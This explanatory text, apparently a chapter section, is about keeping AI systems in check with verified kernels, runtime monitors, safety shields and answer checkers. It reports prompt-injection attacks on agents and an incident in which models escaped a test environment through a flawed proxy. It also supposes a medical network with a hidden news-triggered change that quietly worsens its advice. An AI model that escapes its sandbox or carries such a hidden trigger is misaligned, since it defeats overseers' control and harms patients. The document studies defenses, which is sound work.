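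Alhindi also tested such limits on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which instructions hidden in emails and documents try to hijack an agent. The share of successful attacks fell from 48% to 7%. When the attacker controlled the agent's own code, the kernel blocked 73% of attacks. In the other cases, the agent presumably already had permission to do what the attacker wanted. The kernel's guarantee was also incomplete, because the integrity proof for the 64-bit Arm platform Alhindi used was still in progress in May 2026.

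A capability controls which functions an agent can call, but not whether a call is right. In Alhindi's example, an approval agent approves a false invoice. The kernel also does not check the meaning of the text agents exchange, so a hidden instruction can pass from the email agent to the invoice agent and then to the coordinator, with every step permitted.

The program around a network can impose finer limits by tracking where data comes from. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a small language for agent programs and proves its security guarantees in Lean. In this language, a sensitive tool can check labels on the data it receives, so a bank tool could block any payment that depends on the text of an email. But many invoices arrive by email, so somebody would have to allow exceptions, and those exceptions could also let a false invoice through.

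Each permitted connection also leads to another program that may have bugs. Alhindi notes that OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 through a flaw in the environment's only outside connection, a proxy for software packages. A verified kernel could have kept them from going around the proxy, but the proxy would still have needed its own proof.

### Overriding a controller before it is too late

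Isolation is not enough if the network has to steer a vehicle. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha published the Simplex architecture, a design for such cases. As Crenshaw (2008) describes it, the system switches between a complex controller built for performance and a simple one built for high assurance. The complex controller normally runs, but a monitor blocks any command that would lead to a state from which the simple controller might not recover.

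The main example in Sha (2008), *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and new, while its backup is based on the 747's controller, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions the backup can handle. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* emphasises that the backup does not have to do everything the complex controller does. It only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again.

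The monitor must act early. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use the example of a train that has to stop before a fixed point. At speed v, with brakes that slow it at a rate B, it needs v²/(2B) metres to stop. If it first accelerates at a rate A for a time T, it needs

vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)

metres in total. The first two terms are the distance it covers while accelerating, and the last is its stopping distance from the higher speed. The monitor lets the network accelerate only if this total is no more than the gap ahead. Otherwise it applies the brakes.

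Suppose the network decides once a second, A is 2 and B is 5 (in metres per second squared), and the train starts at 20 metres per second with a gap of 100 metres. This is what happens if the network always tries to accelerate:

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Needed to accelerate, then stop (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 69.4 | Accelerates |
| 1 | 22 | 79 | 80.6 | Brakes |
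| 2 | 17 | 59.5 | 54.1 | Accelerates |
| 3 | 19 | 41.5 | 64.1 | Brakes |
| 4 | 14 | 25 | 40.6 | Brakes |
| 5 | 9 | 13.5 | 22.1 | Brakes |
| 6 | 4 | 7 | 8.6 | Brakes |

The train stops with 5.4 metres to spare. After one second it could have stopped within 48.4 metres and had 79 metres left, but the monitor had to brake because after another second of acceleration the train could not have stopped in time.

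The invariant is that the stopping distance never exceeds the gap. Braking shortens both by the same amount, and the monitor allows an acceleration only if the invariant will still hold afterward, so the proof needs no assumptions about the network.

It does rely on an assumption about the brakes, as the calculation for two cars did. If B is 3 on wet rails, the train needs 80.7 metres to stop from 22 metres per second but has only 79. A designer could assume that B is always 3, but then the monitor would block even the first acceleration on dry rails. Feng and colleagues instead let the monitor start with cautious assumptions and relax them as it measures how the train responds. Since the measurements are noisy, this guarantees only that the probability of failure is below a limit.

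For some systems, an algorithm can work out the monitor's rules. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) start with a safety specification and a rough model of the environment. Their algorithm treats control as a game in which the environment may make any move the model allows, and it finds every state from which the agent can stay safe forever. The resulting program, called a *shield*, blocks any action that could lead out of those states.

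One example is a tank that holds 100 litres. Once its valve opens, it must stay open for at least three seconds, and up to 6 litres can flow in during that time while none flows out. The shield therefore keeps the valve closed if the tank contains more than 93 litres. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

In another test, a network learned to drive a simulated car. It never crashed with a shield, even during training, but without one it was still crashing when training ended. However, a network trained with a shield may depend on it. If the network receives the reward for whatever safe action the shield substitutes, training doesn't discourage unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay in place afterward.

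A limited backup controller also limits the network. The system in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) switches between several backups to give the main controller more freedom. It stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

All of these monitors need accurate information. If a vision network reports a gap of 100 metres when the real gap is 40, the braking calculation is useless. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies the idea to perception instead of control.

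A monitor also needs protection from the network it monitors. The first item on Sha's list of things to verify is that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple one. The HACMS helicopter combined such isolation with an override. Fisher and colleagues describe a verified program that keeps the helicopter inside a defined area whatever its other software does, while seL4 protects that program from tampering.

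A backup for a general AI system is much harder to find. A train is safe when it stands still, but a successor that manages a power grid could cause harm by stopping, and nobody has a simple verified program that could take over. The monitor would also need to detect when a mistake is about to become irreversible. Engineers can calculate that for a train, but not for a business plan or a course of medical treatment.

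### Checking the answer

Sometimes the enclosure can check the network's answer directly instead of predicting what will happen. Sha illustrates this with sorting. A fast, unverified program may rearrange the items in a list but cannot change, add or delete any. A verified checker then goes through the list once to confirm that it is in order. If it isn't, or if the program takes too long, a slower verified program sorts the list instead. The final answer is always right, even if the unverified sorter is a network or a person.

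Proof-carrying code relies on the same idea. Klein and colleagues also relied on it when they compared seL4's compiled code with its C code, as did Kaashoek and Zeldovich when they used Rocq to check the agents' proofs about xv6.

If the task has a complete specification, this approach can guarantee functional correctness, which isolation and overrides cannot. It also lets people get an explicit program, such as a braking controller with a proof, from a network they don't trust.

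This works only if someone can define a correct answer and checking answers is practical. When several answers are correct, the checker also doesn't control which one the network gives. A list of numbers has only one correct order, so a malicious sorter can affect only how long the answer takes. But Chlipala's email server can leak secrets through the order of its messages.

An answer can also pass the check and still cause harm when used. For example, a tool that checks that machine code matches its source code would accept a correctly compiled virus.

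### What an explicit successor would add

Consider again the four rules for a program that gives medical advice. Besides checking the dose in a network's output, an enclosure can control what the network receives, which helps with the other three rules:

- To make sure the network reads only one patient's records, the enclosure gives it no others.
- To make sure a doctor hears about conflicting allergy records, it compares the records before the network receives them.
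- To prevent mistakes with units, it can convert every figure in advance, but the network may still convert one wrongly while working out its advice.

Only the last rule depends on what happens inside the network.

Limits on memory, files and running time don't depend on it either. For example, the xv6 theorem shows that the kernel is protected from any program in its sandbox, though that program can still print anything. Proving such limits separately for an explicit successor would add little. The enclosure's proof can also cover every later successor with the same permissions, whereas each new explicit program needs a new proof.

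Secrets are harder to protect. If a network writes to outsiders and doesn't need the secret, the enclosure can withhold it. But a network that writes to a patient's insurer may need the medical records, and its choice of words could reveal more than the insurer should know. If an explicit program wrote the letter, people could try to prove that the text depends only on the facts the insurer may know.

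An explicit successor has the clearest advantage over a neural network when the property to be verified concerns how the system reasons. For example, a rule might forbid a planner from using any information about the world except the probabilities in a given table. Nobody could even write down that rule for a typical trained network.

Another example is a hidden change in behaviour. Suppose a network gives good medical advice until it reads about a particular event in the news, then recommends worse treatments that still obey every rule. The enclosure would let these recommendations through, and tests before the event might not reveal the change. If the successor were an explicit program with a separate part for choosing treatments, people could prove that this part gives the same answer whatever is in the news.
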